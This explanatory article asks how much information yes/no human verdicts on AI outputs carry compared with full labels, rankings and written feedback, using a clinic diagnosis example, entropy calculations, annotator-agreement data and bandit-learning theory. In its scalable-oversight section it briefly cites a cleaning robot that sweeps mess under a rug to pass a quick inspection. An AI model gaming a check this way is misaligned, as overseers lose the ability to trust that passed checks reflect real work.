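# Yes/no human judgements of AI outputs and how much they tell compared with fuller labels

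## What people can be asked about an AI system's output

In AI development, human feedback is what people say when asked to judge an AI system's outputs. Developers use it to train systems, measure how good they are, and decide whether a system may go ahead with an action. The simplest reply is a yes or no on whether an output is correct. People can also give a score, pick the better of two outputs, write comments, or supply the correct answer themselves. Richer replies mostly take longer to give, and the people best able to give them are often expensive, so anyone with a fixed budget has to choose what to ask.

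Suppose a clinic has 1,000 hard medical cases. An AI system reads each patient's record, assigns the illness to one of four causes (heart disease, cancer, infection or autoimmune disease) and writes a short explanation. The clinic can pay for some specialist hours, but far fewer than it would take to work through every record, and each specialist knows only one of the four fields well. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from a similar situation, with the example of a cardiologist who can tell that an illness is unrelated to the heart but doesn't know what it is.

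### The kinds of answer

Suppose the system answers "infection" for patient 417, but the true cause is an autoimmune disease. The clinic could ask a specialist any of these questions.

| Kind of answer | Question | Reply for patient 417 | What the clinic still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | Is "infection" correct? | No | Which of the other three causes is right |
| Complementary label ("not this one") | To a cardiologist: can you rule out heart disease? | Not heart disease | Which of the remaining three is right, and so whether the system is |
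| Comparison | Which of these two explanations is better? | The second | Whether either is right |
| Score | How good is this explanation, from 1 to 5? | 2 | What is wrong with it, and whether a colleague's 2 means the same |
| Ranking | Put the four causes in order of likelihood | Autoimmune disease, infection, cancer, heart disease | How far the first is ahead of the second |
| Full label | What is the cause? | Autoimmune disease | Where the system's reasoning went astray |
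| Correction | Change the explanation so that it is right | A rewritten explanation | Which of the changes mattered most |
| Written feedback | What is wrong with it? | "It leaves out the positive antibody test" | How serious the fault is beside faults in other cases |

Some of these overlap when there is a fixed list of four causes. A "no" to "infection" is a complementary label, because it names one option as wrong, while a "yes" would have been a full label. The "no" and the cardiologist's "not heart disease" each leave three possible causes, so both are partial labels, meaning answers that narrow the possibilities without settling which one is correct. Yin and colleagues estimate a system's accuracy from large numbers of such replies. A "no" is much less informative for free text, because rejecting a treatment plan rules out only that plan and leaves every other plan someone could write.

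The replies also differ in how long they stay useful. Once the clinic knows that patient 417 has an autoimmune disease, it can mark every later version of the system on that case without asking anyone again. If it knows only that "infection" was wrong, it can mark only the later versions that repeat that answer.

To give a score, a person rates one output on its own. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a score as a number from a fixed set, which may run from 1 to 10 or contain only −1 and 1, so a yes/no answer counts as the coarsest possible score. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists a version in between, with the values incorrect, partially correct and correct. To make a comparison, a person looks at two outputs side by side and judges one better than, worse than or equal to the other. This is ordinal feedback, which gives the order of the outputs but not the distance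 between them. Cardinal feedback also includes how much better one output is, and scores are an attempt to capture this. Developers do not always keep the extra detail. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, people marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced those marks to better or worse before training on them.

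The preferred answer in a comparison can be wrong. Lambert notes that all the answers may be incorrect and that a model can still learn from the choice. That may be good enough for training, but a clinic can't use the comparison to establish whether patient 417 has the right diagnosis.

Full labels, corrections and written feedback require the specialist to produce something, which is usually harder than judging. Lambert attributes the practice of collecting preferences to the intuition that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the tradeoff between the richness and the efficiency of feedback among the method's fundamental limitations. Written feedback is rich, since one comment can carry a great deal of information, but it is hard to turn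 into a training signal, partly because people write imprecisely. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, calls the pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback". That description is fair, but because the clinic pays by the hour, a limited reply may still be the best value for money.

Whichever kind of reply the clinic wants, it can ask about a whole output or part of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that judging the whole output gives the person more context but leaves it unclear which part led to the judgement. Judgements of single steps are easier to learn from but tedious to give.

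### Training, measuring, and approving

A "no" on patient 417 can go to three quite different uses, and they put different demands on it.

Training uses the reply, along with many others, to adjust the system. One mistaken reply among thousands does little harm, but a mistake that all the specialists share does more, because the system will learn it.

When the clinic is measuring the system, the reply counts toward an estimate of how many of the 1,000 cases the system got right. The clinic has to pick the cases at random, or at least know how it picked them, because specialists who look only at the strangest records will make the system seem worse than it is. It also has to keep these cases out of training, or the test will overstate the system's accuracy. The specialist may see the same screen whether the reply is used for training or measurement. Lambert observes that companies collect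 users' preferences through everyday products, sometimes to train the next model and sometimes only to compare models.

When the clinic uses the specialist's reply to approve or stop an action, patient 417's treatment waits for that reply, and other replies can't average out a mistake. If the specialist wrongly approves "infection", the patient gets the wrong drugs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this kind of oversight as a safety layer, which includes handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considers having a person check potentially unsafe actions, but warns that a system may take too many of them, or take them too fast, for anyone to keep up. A reply that is useful for stopping an action can also be poor training data. Kaufmann and colleagues class the emergency stop as a supplement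 to other feedback, because stops are rare and each carries little information about what the system should have done.

### RLHF and the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train on such replies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that its designers must define in advance. Nobody knows how to define that reward for a task like "explain this diagnosis well". Kaufmann and colleagues describe RLHF as two alternating phases. In the first, the developers select some of the system's outputs, ask people about them, and fit a model that predicts the reward from the replies. In the second, which can run without the people present, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

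The fitted model is the reward model. It takes a request and an output and returns a single number. In the most common version, which Lambert sets out, it learns from comparisons by the Bradley–Terry formula: if outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two explanations with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reward model trained only on comparisons has no score above which an explanation counts as correct. Developers who need such a threshold can instead train an outcome reward model on correct/incorrect labels. This model estimates the probability that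 an answer is right. Lambert calls it a fairly niche tool, useful mainly for tasks that depend on reasoning. Either kind of model can score far more explanations than the specialists could read, but it also reproduces their errors.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

To compare a yes/no answer with a fuller one, it helps to have a unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a question whose two answers were equally likely. Entropy is the average information, in bits, that one gains by learning an uncertain outcome. For a yes/no outcome in which "yes" has probability p, the entropy is

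H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

A fair coin has p = 0.5, and H(0.5) is exactly 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, tails gives 3.32 bits but comes up on only one toss in ten. Heads gives just 0.15 bits because it was expected, so the average, H(0.9), is about 0.47 bits. Verdicts on a system that is nearly always right also give little information on average, for the same reason. Outcomes with more than two possible values can hold more than 1 bit. Four equally likely causes, for example, hold 2 bits, the same as two fair coin tosses.

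Entropy measures how unpredictable a reply is, and an unpredictable reply can still be worthless. Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that an answer removes from the uncertainty about the thing one wants to know:

mutual information = entropy before the answer − average entropy left after it

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, leaving one bit of uncertainty about which side is up. Someone who has looked and tells the truth removes all of that uncertainty. Someone who guesses at random without looking removes none of it, even though their answer has just as much entropy.

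The same gap appears when the specialists rank causes. Four causes can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking can have up to 4.6 bits of entropy. But if the clinic wants only the true cause and starts with no reason to favour any of the four, no reply can remove more than 2 bits of uncertainty about it. Developers who overlook this gap can choose poor questions. Kaufmann and colleagues warn against selecting the comparisons whose answers have the highest average entropy, because those tend to be pairs so alike that the person's choice is close to random.

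### When nobody can judge the whole output

So far, at least one person at the clinic could answer the question. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems when good human judgement is scarce, expensive or unreliable. Researchers have used the term in two different ways.

The older meaning concerns the time and money that good supervision takes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot should be judged by how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend those hours on every training example. The developers therefore rely on quick questions, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug passes. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) uses the same meaning and treats the problem as how to get good supervision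 for less money.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, instead define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it similarly, with less capable systems overseeing more capable ones. The difference matters for a budget because more specialist hours solve the problem under the first definition, but may do very little to help people supervise systems that outperform them.

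Some outputs are too long for people to judge in the time they have. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working without help, four of the five participants got 49% right. The fifth got 89%, and the researchers left that person out of their results. Answering questions is a different task from judging someone else's answers, but a specialist with five minutes for a thick patient record is in a similar position. The reliability of a reply also depends heavily on who gives it, as the spread between participants shows.

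Other outputs are hard to judge because they are too technical or cross too many disciplines. Yin and colleagues argue that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so no single person can verify the whole solution to some problems. For example, a patient whose symptoms could indicate a tumour or an immune disorder needs an oncologist and an immunologist, and neither specialist might be able to verify the system's answer without the other.

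The volume of AI output also limits human review. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists speed, as well as missing expertise, among the reasons human supervision scales badly. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect AI to produce more than people can review long before it produces work that experts can't understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found code contributions rising and human review comments per line falling. This fits their argument, though fewer comments need not mean worse review. Scalable-oversight protocols such as debate are meant to help, but Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

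### The decisions, in order

The clinic has five choices to make, and it should make them in this order, because each one limits the next.

1. What must be learned? The clinic may want to know whether the system is accurate enough to use, or how to improve the next version, or whether patient 417 can start treatment today. A set of replies that serves one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.
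2. Which question should the specialists answer? If only the accuracy matters, a yes or no may do. If the clinic wants to know why the system overlooks antibody tests, somebody has to write that down. The question must also be one that the available specialist can answer, and for a cardiologist facing an obscure immune disorder that may be only "is it the heart?"
3. About which outputs? The budget will not cover 1,000 records. A random sample suits measurement. For training, the doubtful cases may teach more, provided the specialists can actually settle them.
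4. How will the clinic use the answers? It can count them, fit a reward model to them, or let each one release or block a treatment. It also has to decide how to combine a few full labels with many cheaper replies.
5. How will it check them? A second specialist can redo some of the cases without seeing the first verdict, or the clinic can wait for laboratory results that settle the cause, and then count how often the first specialist approved a wrong answer.

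## Calculating how much one yes/no answer tells

Suppose the clinic asks its specialists whether the system's diagnoses are correct. The number of bits it gets from each reply depends on how often the system is right, how often the specialist is wrong, and what the clinic is trying to find out. The clinic can estimate the total in five steps, before paying for many specialist hours.

### Step 1: Find the ceiling

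A yes/no answer has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this limit the main drawback of using people only to label examples.

An answer reaches that ceiling only when yes and no are equally likely. If the system is right 90% of the time, even a specialist who never errs provides only 0.47 bits per verdict, the same as a flip of the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. If the system is right 99% of the time, the figure falls to H(0.99) = 0.08 bits, most of which comes from the rare "no". The clinic then needs about 12 verdicts to learn as much as it would from one verdict on a system that is right half the time.

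### Step 2: Subtract for mistakes

Real specialists do err. Take a balanced question, where yes and no are equally likely to be true, and an evaluator who is wrong with probability e either way. The answer then carries

1 − H(e) bits

A yes/no answer gives 0.53 bits of information at a 10% error rate, 0.19 bits at 25%, and none at 50%. Errors remove so much information because the clinic doesn't know which replies are wrong. After a reply from someone with a 10% error rate, it is only 90% sure, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

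In *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed three people 100 photographs that a neural network had labelled, half of them correctly, and asked whether each label was right. On average, they answered correctly 92.3% of the time. If their mistakes fell equally on the correct and incorrect labels, each answer carried about 0.61 bits of information, though Hu and colleagues count it as a full bit when they compare budgets.

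When good and bad outputs are not equally common, the clinic has to combine both corrections:

information = H(share of "yes" replies) − H(e)

Suppose 90% of the diagnoses are good and the specialist errs 10% of the time.

1. The specialist approves 90% of the good diagnoses and 10% of the bad ones, so the share of "yes" replies is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
2. The entropy of the reply is H(0.82) = 0.68 bits.
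3. Of this, H(0.1) = 0.47 bits come from the specialist's own mistakes.
4. The remaining 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits are about the diagnosis.

A "yes" raises the chance that the diagnosis is right from 90% to about 99%. A "no" lowers it to 50%, because among 1,000 diagnoses the specialist would reject 90 correct ones and 90 wrong ones. The clinic is therefore less certain after a "no" than before it asked, and it needs a second look before it discards the diagnosis.

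The formula assumes that the specialist is wrong equally often on good and bad diagnoses. An evaluator who approves every diagnosis is also right 90% of the time here, but provides no information. If the two error rates differ, the clinic should calculate H(e) separately for good and bad diagnoses, then average the results, weighted by how common each kind is.

### Step 3: Check what the question rules out

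So far the clinic has wanted to know only whether a proposed diagnosis is right. Finding the cause itself takes more information, and which question the clinic asks matters more.

With K equally likely options, "is it option k?" gets a "yes" with probability 1/K, so an errorless answer gives H(1/K) bits on average. A "yes" identifies the correct option and gives log2 K bits, while a "no" leaves K − 1 options and gives only log2(K/(K − 1)) bits. A question can also cover a set of options. For example, "Is it heart disease or cancer?" splits the clinic's four causes in half, and a second question of the same kind identifies the cause.

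| Equally likely options | Bits needed | Average bits from "is it option k?" | Bits from a "no" | Average answers needed, one option at a time | Average answers needed, halving the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 8.4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 500 | about 10 |

Asking about one cause at a time works about as well as asking about half of them when the clinic has four to consider, but with a thousand it takes far too many questions unless the clinic has some idea where to start. Errors widen the relative gap between the two methods. With 16 equally likely options and a 10% error rate, the information from a question about a single option falls from 0.34 bits to 0.14, and a "yes" is wrong more often than right. The information from a question about half the options falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

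These figures assume that all options are equally likely, which is usually not the case in practice. Suppose half of the clinic's patients have an infection, a quarter have an autoimmune disease, an eighth have heart disease and an eighth have cancer. The uncertainty is then 1.75 bits. If the clinic asks first about infection, then about autoimmune disease and then about cancer, it needs 1.75 answers on average, and no other yes/no questions could need fewer. A question about a single option tells little when "yes" is unlikely, but a decent guess makes "yes" more likely. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the network chose among 100 classes, and its guesses were right for 25,300 of the 47,000 images they asked about. At that success rate, an answer can give almost one bit, compared with 0.08 bits for a blind guess among 100 classes.

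A full label also has less advantage over a yes/no answer when the system's guess is usually right. If the clinic's system is right 90% of the time, and the other three causes are equally likely whenever it is wrong, the full label gives 0.63 bits of information and a correct yes/no answer gives 0.47. If the system is right only a quarter of the time, the full label gives 2 bits and the yes/no answer gives 0.81.

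*Optimal and Efficient Binary Questioning for Human-in-the-Loop Annotation* (Marchesoni-Acland, Kherroubi and colleagues, 2023) takes a general rule for the best set of questions from coding theory. The average number of yes/no questions needed to settle the answer cannot be lower than the entropy, and a method called Huffman coding comes within one question of that limit. The method merges the two least likely possibilities into a group, treats that group as a single possibility, and repeats until everything is in one group. The questioner then works back down, asking at each split which group contains the answer.

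People have to answer these questions, which limits what can be asked. Hu and colleagues allowed only one class per question because asking about arbitrary sets would give labellers much more work. At the clinic, a cardiologist can answer "is it the heart?" but may not be able to answer "is it the heart or an infection?" Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues studied labelling whole datasets, where the best questions concern every item at once. They judged such questions unacceptable for users and found the method too slow to compute even for 20 items.

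Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues' practical substitute is to guess the labels of several items and ask whether all the guesses are right. If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, "are all six of these diagnoses correct?" has a 53% chance of a "yes", so an errorless answer gives nearly a full bit, compared with 0.47 bits for a question about one diagnosis. But someone still has to read six records to answer it. Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues count each answer as one unit of effort, and concede that the real time probably lies between that and the time needed to check every item. The method suits photographs that a person can judge at a glance far better than it suits medical records.

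### Step 4: Count only the bits about the target

A ranking of the four causes can have more entropy than the information it provides about the true cause, and the gap can be far wider for written comments. Suppose a specialist's comment on patient 417 was equally likely to be any of a million texts, which gives it about 20 bits of entropy. If the clinic wants to know only whether "infection" was right, and had thought the chances even, the comment can remove at most one bit of uncertainty. It may remove less, since someone could also criticize a correct diagnosis by saying "it leaves out the positive antibody test". The other 19 bits might concern the test, the patient's age or the specialist's wording, and some of them may still help a developer repair the system.

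The clinic therefore has to decide what it wants to learn before it calculates how much an answer tells. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues do this when they choose questions for teaching a classifier. They measure the mutual information between the reply and the classification rule they want to learn, and ignore any other information in the reply.

Under the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. Suppose a patient's illness shapes the record, a specialist who has seen only the record writes a comment, and a clerk uses only the comment to assign a score. The score can't contain more information about the illness than the comment does, and the comment can't contain more than the record. Averaging the scores, or fitting a reward model to them, won't recover a symptom that nobody wrote down. Processing can make information easier to use, and it doesn't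 have to lose any. The limit no longer applies once somebody brings in new evidence, for example if the clerk looks up the patient's blood test.

### Step 5: Discount repeated answers

Suppose the clinic asks five specialists the same balanced question, and each is wrong 25% of the time, independently of the others. One answer carries 0.19 bits, but the five together carry less than five times that (0.94 bits) because their answers overlap. Once three specialists have said "no", the fourth will probably say it too, so the fourth answer tells the clinic less than the first did.

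If the clinic goes by the majority, it is misled whenever three or more specialists are wrong. The probability of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 = 0.104

The majority verdict therefore carries 1 − H(0.104) = 0.52 bits, less than three times as much as one answer for five times the work. Answers from more reliable specialists overlap more. At 10% error, five answers counted separately would add up to 2.7 bits, but a yes/no question can yield at most one bit, and the majority verdict carries 0.93 bits.

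The clinic can do a little better by recording how the vote split. A 5–0 vote is wrong one time in 244 and a 3–2 vote one time in four, but both give the same majority verdict. Recording the split raises the total from 0.52 to 0.61 bits and also shows which cases are hard. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each language model response, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the items. An automated judge matched the humans' most common label more often where the humans agreed more.

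This calculation assumes that the specialists make mistakes independently. Specialists who tend to make the same mistakes add much less information. If the clinic instead had each of the five specialists judge a different patient's diagnosis, it would get the full 0.94 bits, spread over five patients. That suits measuring the system's accuracy, but not deciding whether patient 417 can start treatment.

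### Turning published agreement rates into bits

Steps 2 and 5 need an error rate, and the clinic often can't measure one because nobody has an answer key. What it can measure is how often two specialists agree. Two people who err independently at rate e agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons between pairs of AI-written research reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time. The formula gives an error rate of 17% for each expert, so one choice carried 1 − H(0.17) = 0.34 bits about which report was better.

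That figure depends on four assumptions: every pair contains a better report, either report is equally likely to be the better one, the experts make unrelated mistakes, and they err at the same rate on every pair. The last assumption is doubtful. Suppose instead that the experts all saw the right answer for 43% of the pairs and each guessed at random on the rest. They would still agree 71.4% of the time, but a single choice would now be wrong 29% of the time and carry only 0.14 bits, unless someone could tell the clear pairs from the others.

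The two readings also imply different limits on a model's accuracy. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. That is right if the experts were guessing at random on the hard pairs. If they were equally likely to err on every pair, a perfect judge would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time, leaving far more room for improvement. The truth is probably in between. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts, and the researchers had deliberately kept pairs of strong reports that were hard to rank.

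Yes/no verdicts on medical answers are closer to the clinic's case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether an AI system's answer met a stated criterion. The physicians said "yes" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and assuming that all did gives an error rate of 13%. The information per verdict is then H(0.77) − H(0.13), or about 0.22 bits. Here too the difficulty varied, with physicians agreeing on clearly good or bad answers and disagreeing on borderline ones. The disagreements were hard to predict from surface features, such as the length of the answer. The best such prediction scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1.

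High agreement between judges can mean very little when nearly every answer is "yes". *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should use its memory of a user's preferences, includes a check in which two people judged whether each of 400 requests was answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they never rejected the same request. They agreed on almost 98% of the requests, about as often as they would have if each had chosen which requests to reject at random.

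Haznitrama and Oh (2026) report a milder case in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*. Their annotators judged whether translations met particular requirements, and most of them said "yes" on about 79% of the items. For translations into Indonesian, two annotators agreed 70% of the time. On a balanced question, that would mean 0.31 bits per answer, but with so many "yes" replies it is about 0.05. Haznitrama and Oh also found low scores on chance-corrected measures of agreement, and they rightly point out that these don't show that the annotators were answering at random. But an annotator can try hard and still give the developers little information. If the annotators were equally likely to misjudge good and bad translations, about 96% of the translations were fine and most of the "no" replies were mistakes.

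The table uses the same assumptions for these results and for *TaP* (2025), in which human annotators comparing pairs of model responses agreed almost 80% of the time.

| Source | What people judged | Agreement | Share of "yes" | Implied error rate | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Which response is better | about 80% | even split assumed | 11% | 0.49 |
| Lv and colleagues | Which research report is better | 71.4% | even split assumed | 17% | 0.34 |
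| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | 77% | 13% | 0.22 |
| Haznitrama and Oh | Whether an Indonesian translation meets a requirement | 70% | about 79% | 18% | 0.05 |

The physicians agreed more often than the experts who compared research reports, but each answer from a physician carried less information because "yes" was already the more likely answer. If evaluators make the same mistakes, all four figures are too high.

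A clinic can get more from each of a specialist's answers by first supplying any missing information. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the request lacked context or was ambiguous, but on only 13% when nothing was uncertain or when the medicine itself was unsettled. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling such gaps won't remove most disputes, but the clinic can supply a missing test result before it pays for a second opinion.

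## How many right/wrong verdicts replace a full label when training a classifier

The calculations so far concern how much we learn about one item from one yes/no answer. A developer training a classifier, a model that assigns each item to one of K classes, doesn't need to determine the class of every item. The model can apply what it learns from some items to others, so the number of yes/no answers that replace a full label depends on how much of that learning transfers.

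In the simplest version of the problem, the model receives an item, guesses its class and learns only whether the guess was right. A "yes" is then equivalent to a full label, and a "no" to a complementary label, which rules out one class. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays, not what the others would have paid. The price of bandit information is the number of mistakes a learner makes with this feedback divided by the number it makes with full labels. Some researchers count the training items the learner needs instead of its mistakes.

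### Where the factor of K comes from

*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2018; first appeared in 2013) describes a crude way to turn verdicts into full labels. The developer guesses a class at random for every item and keeps only the items that get a "yes". With K classes, one guess in K is right on average, so each full label takes about K verdicts. That means about 4 verdicts at the clinic and 1,000 in a task with 1,000 classes. The method does not work for free text, where K has no limit. A random guess is as likely to be right on a hard item as on an easy one, so the labels collected are a fair sample. Guesses from a good model get more "yes" verdicts, but the resulting labels are no longer a fair sample.

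Throwing away every "no" looks wasteful, but in the worst case no learner can do much better. Daniely and Halbertal prove this with a guessing game. An opponent picks one of the K classes at random and shows the learner the same item K − 1 times. With full labels, the learner makes at most one mistake. With verdicts, its first guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, and it then faces the same game with one class fewer. Working up from K = 2, the expected number of mistakes is at least

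(K − 1)/K × (1 + (K − 2)/2) = (K − 1)/2

The average number of mistakes per item is (K − 1)/2 for K classes, or 1.5 for 4 classes and 499.5 for 1,000. If the class of one item reveals nothing about the class of any other, the learner has to start guessing again for each new item, and the average can't fall below (K − 1)/2.

### The price when items arrive in the worst order

Daniely and Halbertal study online learning, in which items arrive one at a time, an adversary picks them to be as difficult as possible, and every wrong guess counts. The learner has a set of candidate rules, each of which assigns one of K classes to every item. If one of these rules is right about every item, the learner makes at most 8K ln K times as many mistakes with right/wrong verdicts as with full labels. For 100 classes, the worst-case ratio is between 50 and about 3,700.

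The algorithm keeps groups of rules that still fit the verdicts and weights each group by how many mistakes it could still cause. It then guesses the class whose rejection would remove the most weight. With K classes, a wrong guess is only guaranteed to remove about 1/(2K) of the weight, which is why the bound depends on K.

When no rule is perfect, theorists measure regret, the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best rule. With K classes and T items, learning from verdicts instead of full labels multiplies regret by at most the order of √(K log(KT)). Ignoring the logarithm, that is roughly √K, or 10 for 100 classes. The factor is smaller than when a perfect rule exists because a learner with full labels also keeps making extra mistakes, not because verdicts are more informative.

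Two papers from 2024 tightened these results. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) removed the logarithm from the perfect-rule case. If each item has one correct class and the learner may randomise its guesses, replacing full labels with right/wrong verdicts multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by at most a constant times K, even if the adversary sees each guess before picking the next item. For a learner that can't randomise, the factor may still be K log K. If the best rule is wrong on r items, a randomised learner makes at most about K(M + r) mistakes, however many items it sees, where M is the worst-case number of mistakes for a non-randomised learner with full labels and a perfect rule.

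The √K penalty can also disappear. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, point out that the earlier proof of that penalty needed items with many correct classes. For one correct class per item and a finite set of N rules, they show that the lowest achievable regret, up to logarithmic factors, is

min(N + √T, √(KT log N))

With full labels it is about √T. For 1,000 rules, 100 classes and a million items, the first term is 2,000, only twice the full-label figure of 1,000, while the second is more than 10,000. The penalty therefore fades when there are few rules and many items. But a modern neural network can represent far more than 1,000 rules, and Erez and colleagues prove that the √K penalty remains for large sets of rules, even if the items arrive at random.

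### The price when only the finished classifier counts

The clinic, by contrast, can draw cases at random, and a wrong guess during training takes up only the specialist's time, so the accuracy of the finished classifier is what matters. Theorists ask how many items a learner needs for its error rate to be within ε of the best rule's with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here the price can fall to a constant. In *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024), Erez, Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where no rule need be perfect. It requires a number of verdicts of the order of

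(K⁹ + 1/ε²) × log(N/δ)

Training with full labels requires about 1/ε² × log(N/δ) examples, so the K⁹ term matters less as ε shrinks. The algorithm starts with random guesses and uses the "yes" replies to find a mixture of rules that usually gives the right class a high probability. It then draws some guesses from that mixture and makes the rest at random. It gives more weight to a "yes" for a guess it was unlikely to make, which corrects for the surplus of easy items.

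K⁹ is enormous, though. For 4 classes it is 262,144, and 1/ε² exceeds it only when ε is below 0.2%. For 100 classes, ε would have to be below one in a billion. The result proves that the penalty can fade when ε is small enough, but a developer with 100 classes can't use it to plan a budget. A better algorithm might have a much smaller term. In their other 2024 paper, Erez and colleagues left open the possibility of a term as small as K/ε, in which case the penalty would fade once ε was below 1/K, or 1% for 100 classes.

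If a perfect rule does exist, the learner needs only about 1/ε full labels, and the number of verdicts needed to replace each one can stay on the order of K however small ε becomes. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of verdicts depends on how many alternative classes the candidate rules leave open at each item when the classes of the other items are already known, added up over the items. The number of full labels depends on the number of items rather than the number of alternatives. A task with 1,000 classes can therefore require far fewer than 1,000 verdicts per full label, provided the rules leave only a handful of classes open for any one item.

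Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm narrows the list of candidate classes for each item in rounds. It first guesses at random among all K classes and uses the "yes" replies to learn a list of about K/2 candidates. It then guesses only from that list, learns a list half as long, and repeats until one class is left.

A developer who wants to be very sure that training succeeds may need more verdicts. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) constructs a problem with many groups of classes in which a "no" is evidence only against the group the learner guessed. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.01% roughly triples the number of verdicts, because the learner has to collect the additional evidence against each group separately. In other problems that are equally hard by Hanneke and colleagues' measure, the same reduction adds a fixed number of verdicts instead of multiplying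 the total.

Asking whether the right class is in a set, rather than whether it is one particular class, would remove much of the need for extra answers. In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) score how hard it is to tell a group of candidates apart with the questions available. For 1,000 candidates, the score is 999 if each question names one class, but 10 if it can name any set. When the questions can always split the candidates into two groups of similar size, the number of answers needed is roughly proportional to the total of these scores. Otherwise, they prove only a looser limit, which grows with the square of the total. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) covers sets chosen at random, where a "yes" works as a partial label and a "no" as several complementary labels.

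### An experiment with one-bit supervision

Hu and colleagues tested whether people's yes/no answers about a network's image labels could replace full labels in training, a method they call one-bit supervision. Their main comparison used CIFAR100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. One network trained on 10,000 full labels, and the other on 3,000 full labels plus a yes/no answer for each of the remaining 47,000 images. A full label counts as log2 100 = 6.64 bits and a yes/no answer as one bit, so the two budgets are almost equal, at 66,400 and 66,900 bits. Both networks could also learn from the images without labels.

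The second network learned in stages. It reached 51% accuracy on new images after training on its 3,000 full labels. It then guessed the classes of 27,000 more images, trained on the yes/no answers to those guesses, and guessed the classes of the remaining 20,000. Hu and colleagues ran the same comparison on Mini-ImageNet, which also has 100 classes and 50,000 training images, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For ImageNet they replaced 128,000 full labels with 30,000 full labels and 977,000 yes/no answers.

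| Dataset | Full labels only | With yes/no answers, "no" discarded | With yes/no answers, "no" used | Gain over full labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 69.76% | 69.39% | 73.76% | 4.00 points |
| Mini-ImageNet | 41.06% | 39.68% | 45.54% | 4.48 points |
| ImageNet | 58.16% | 55.64% | 60.40% | 2.24 points |

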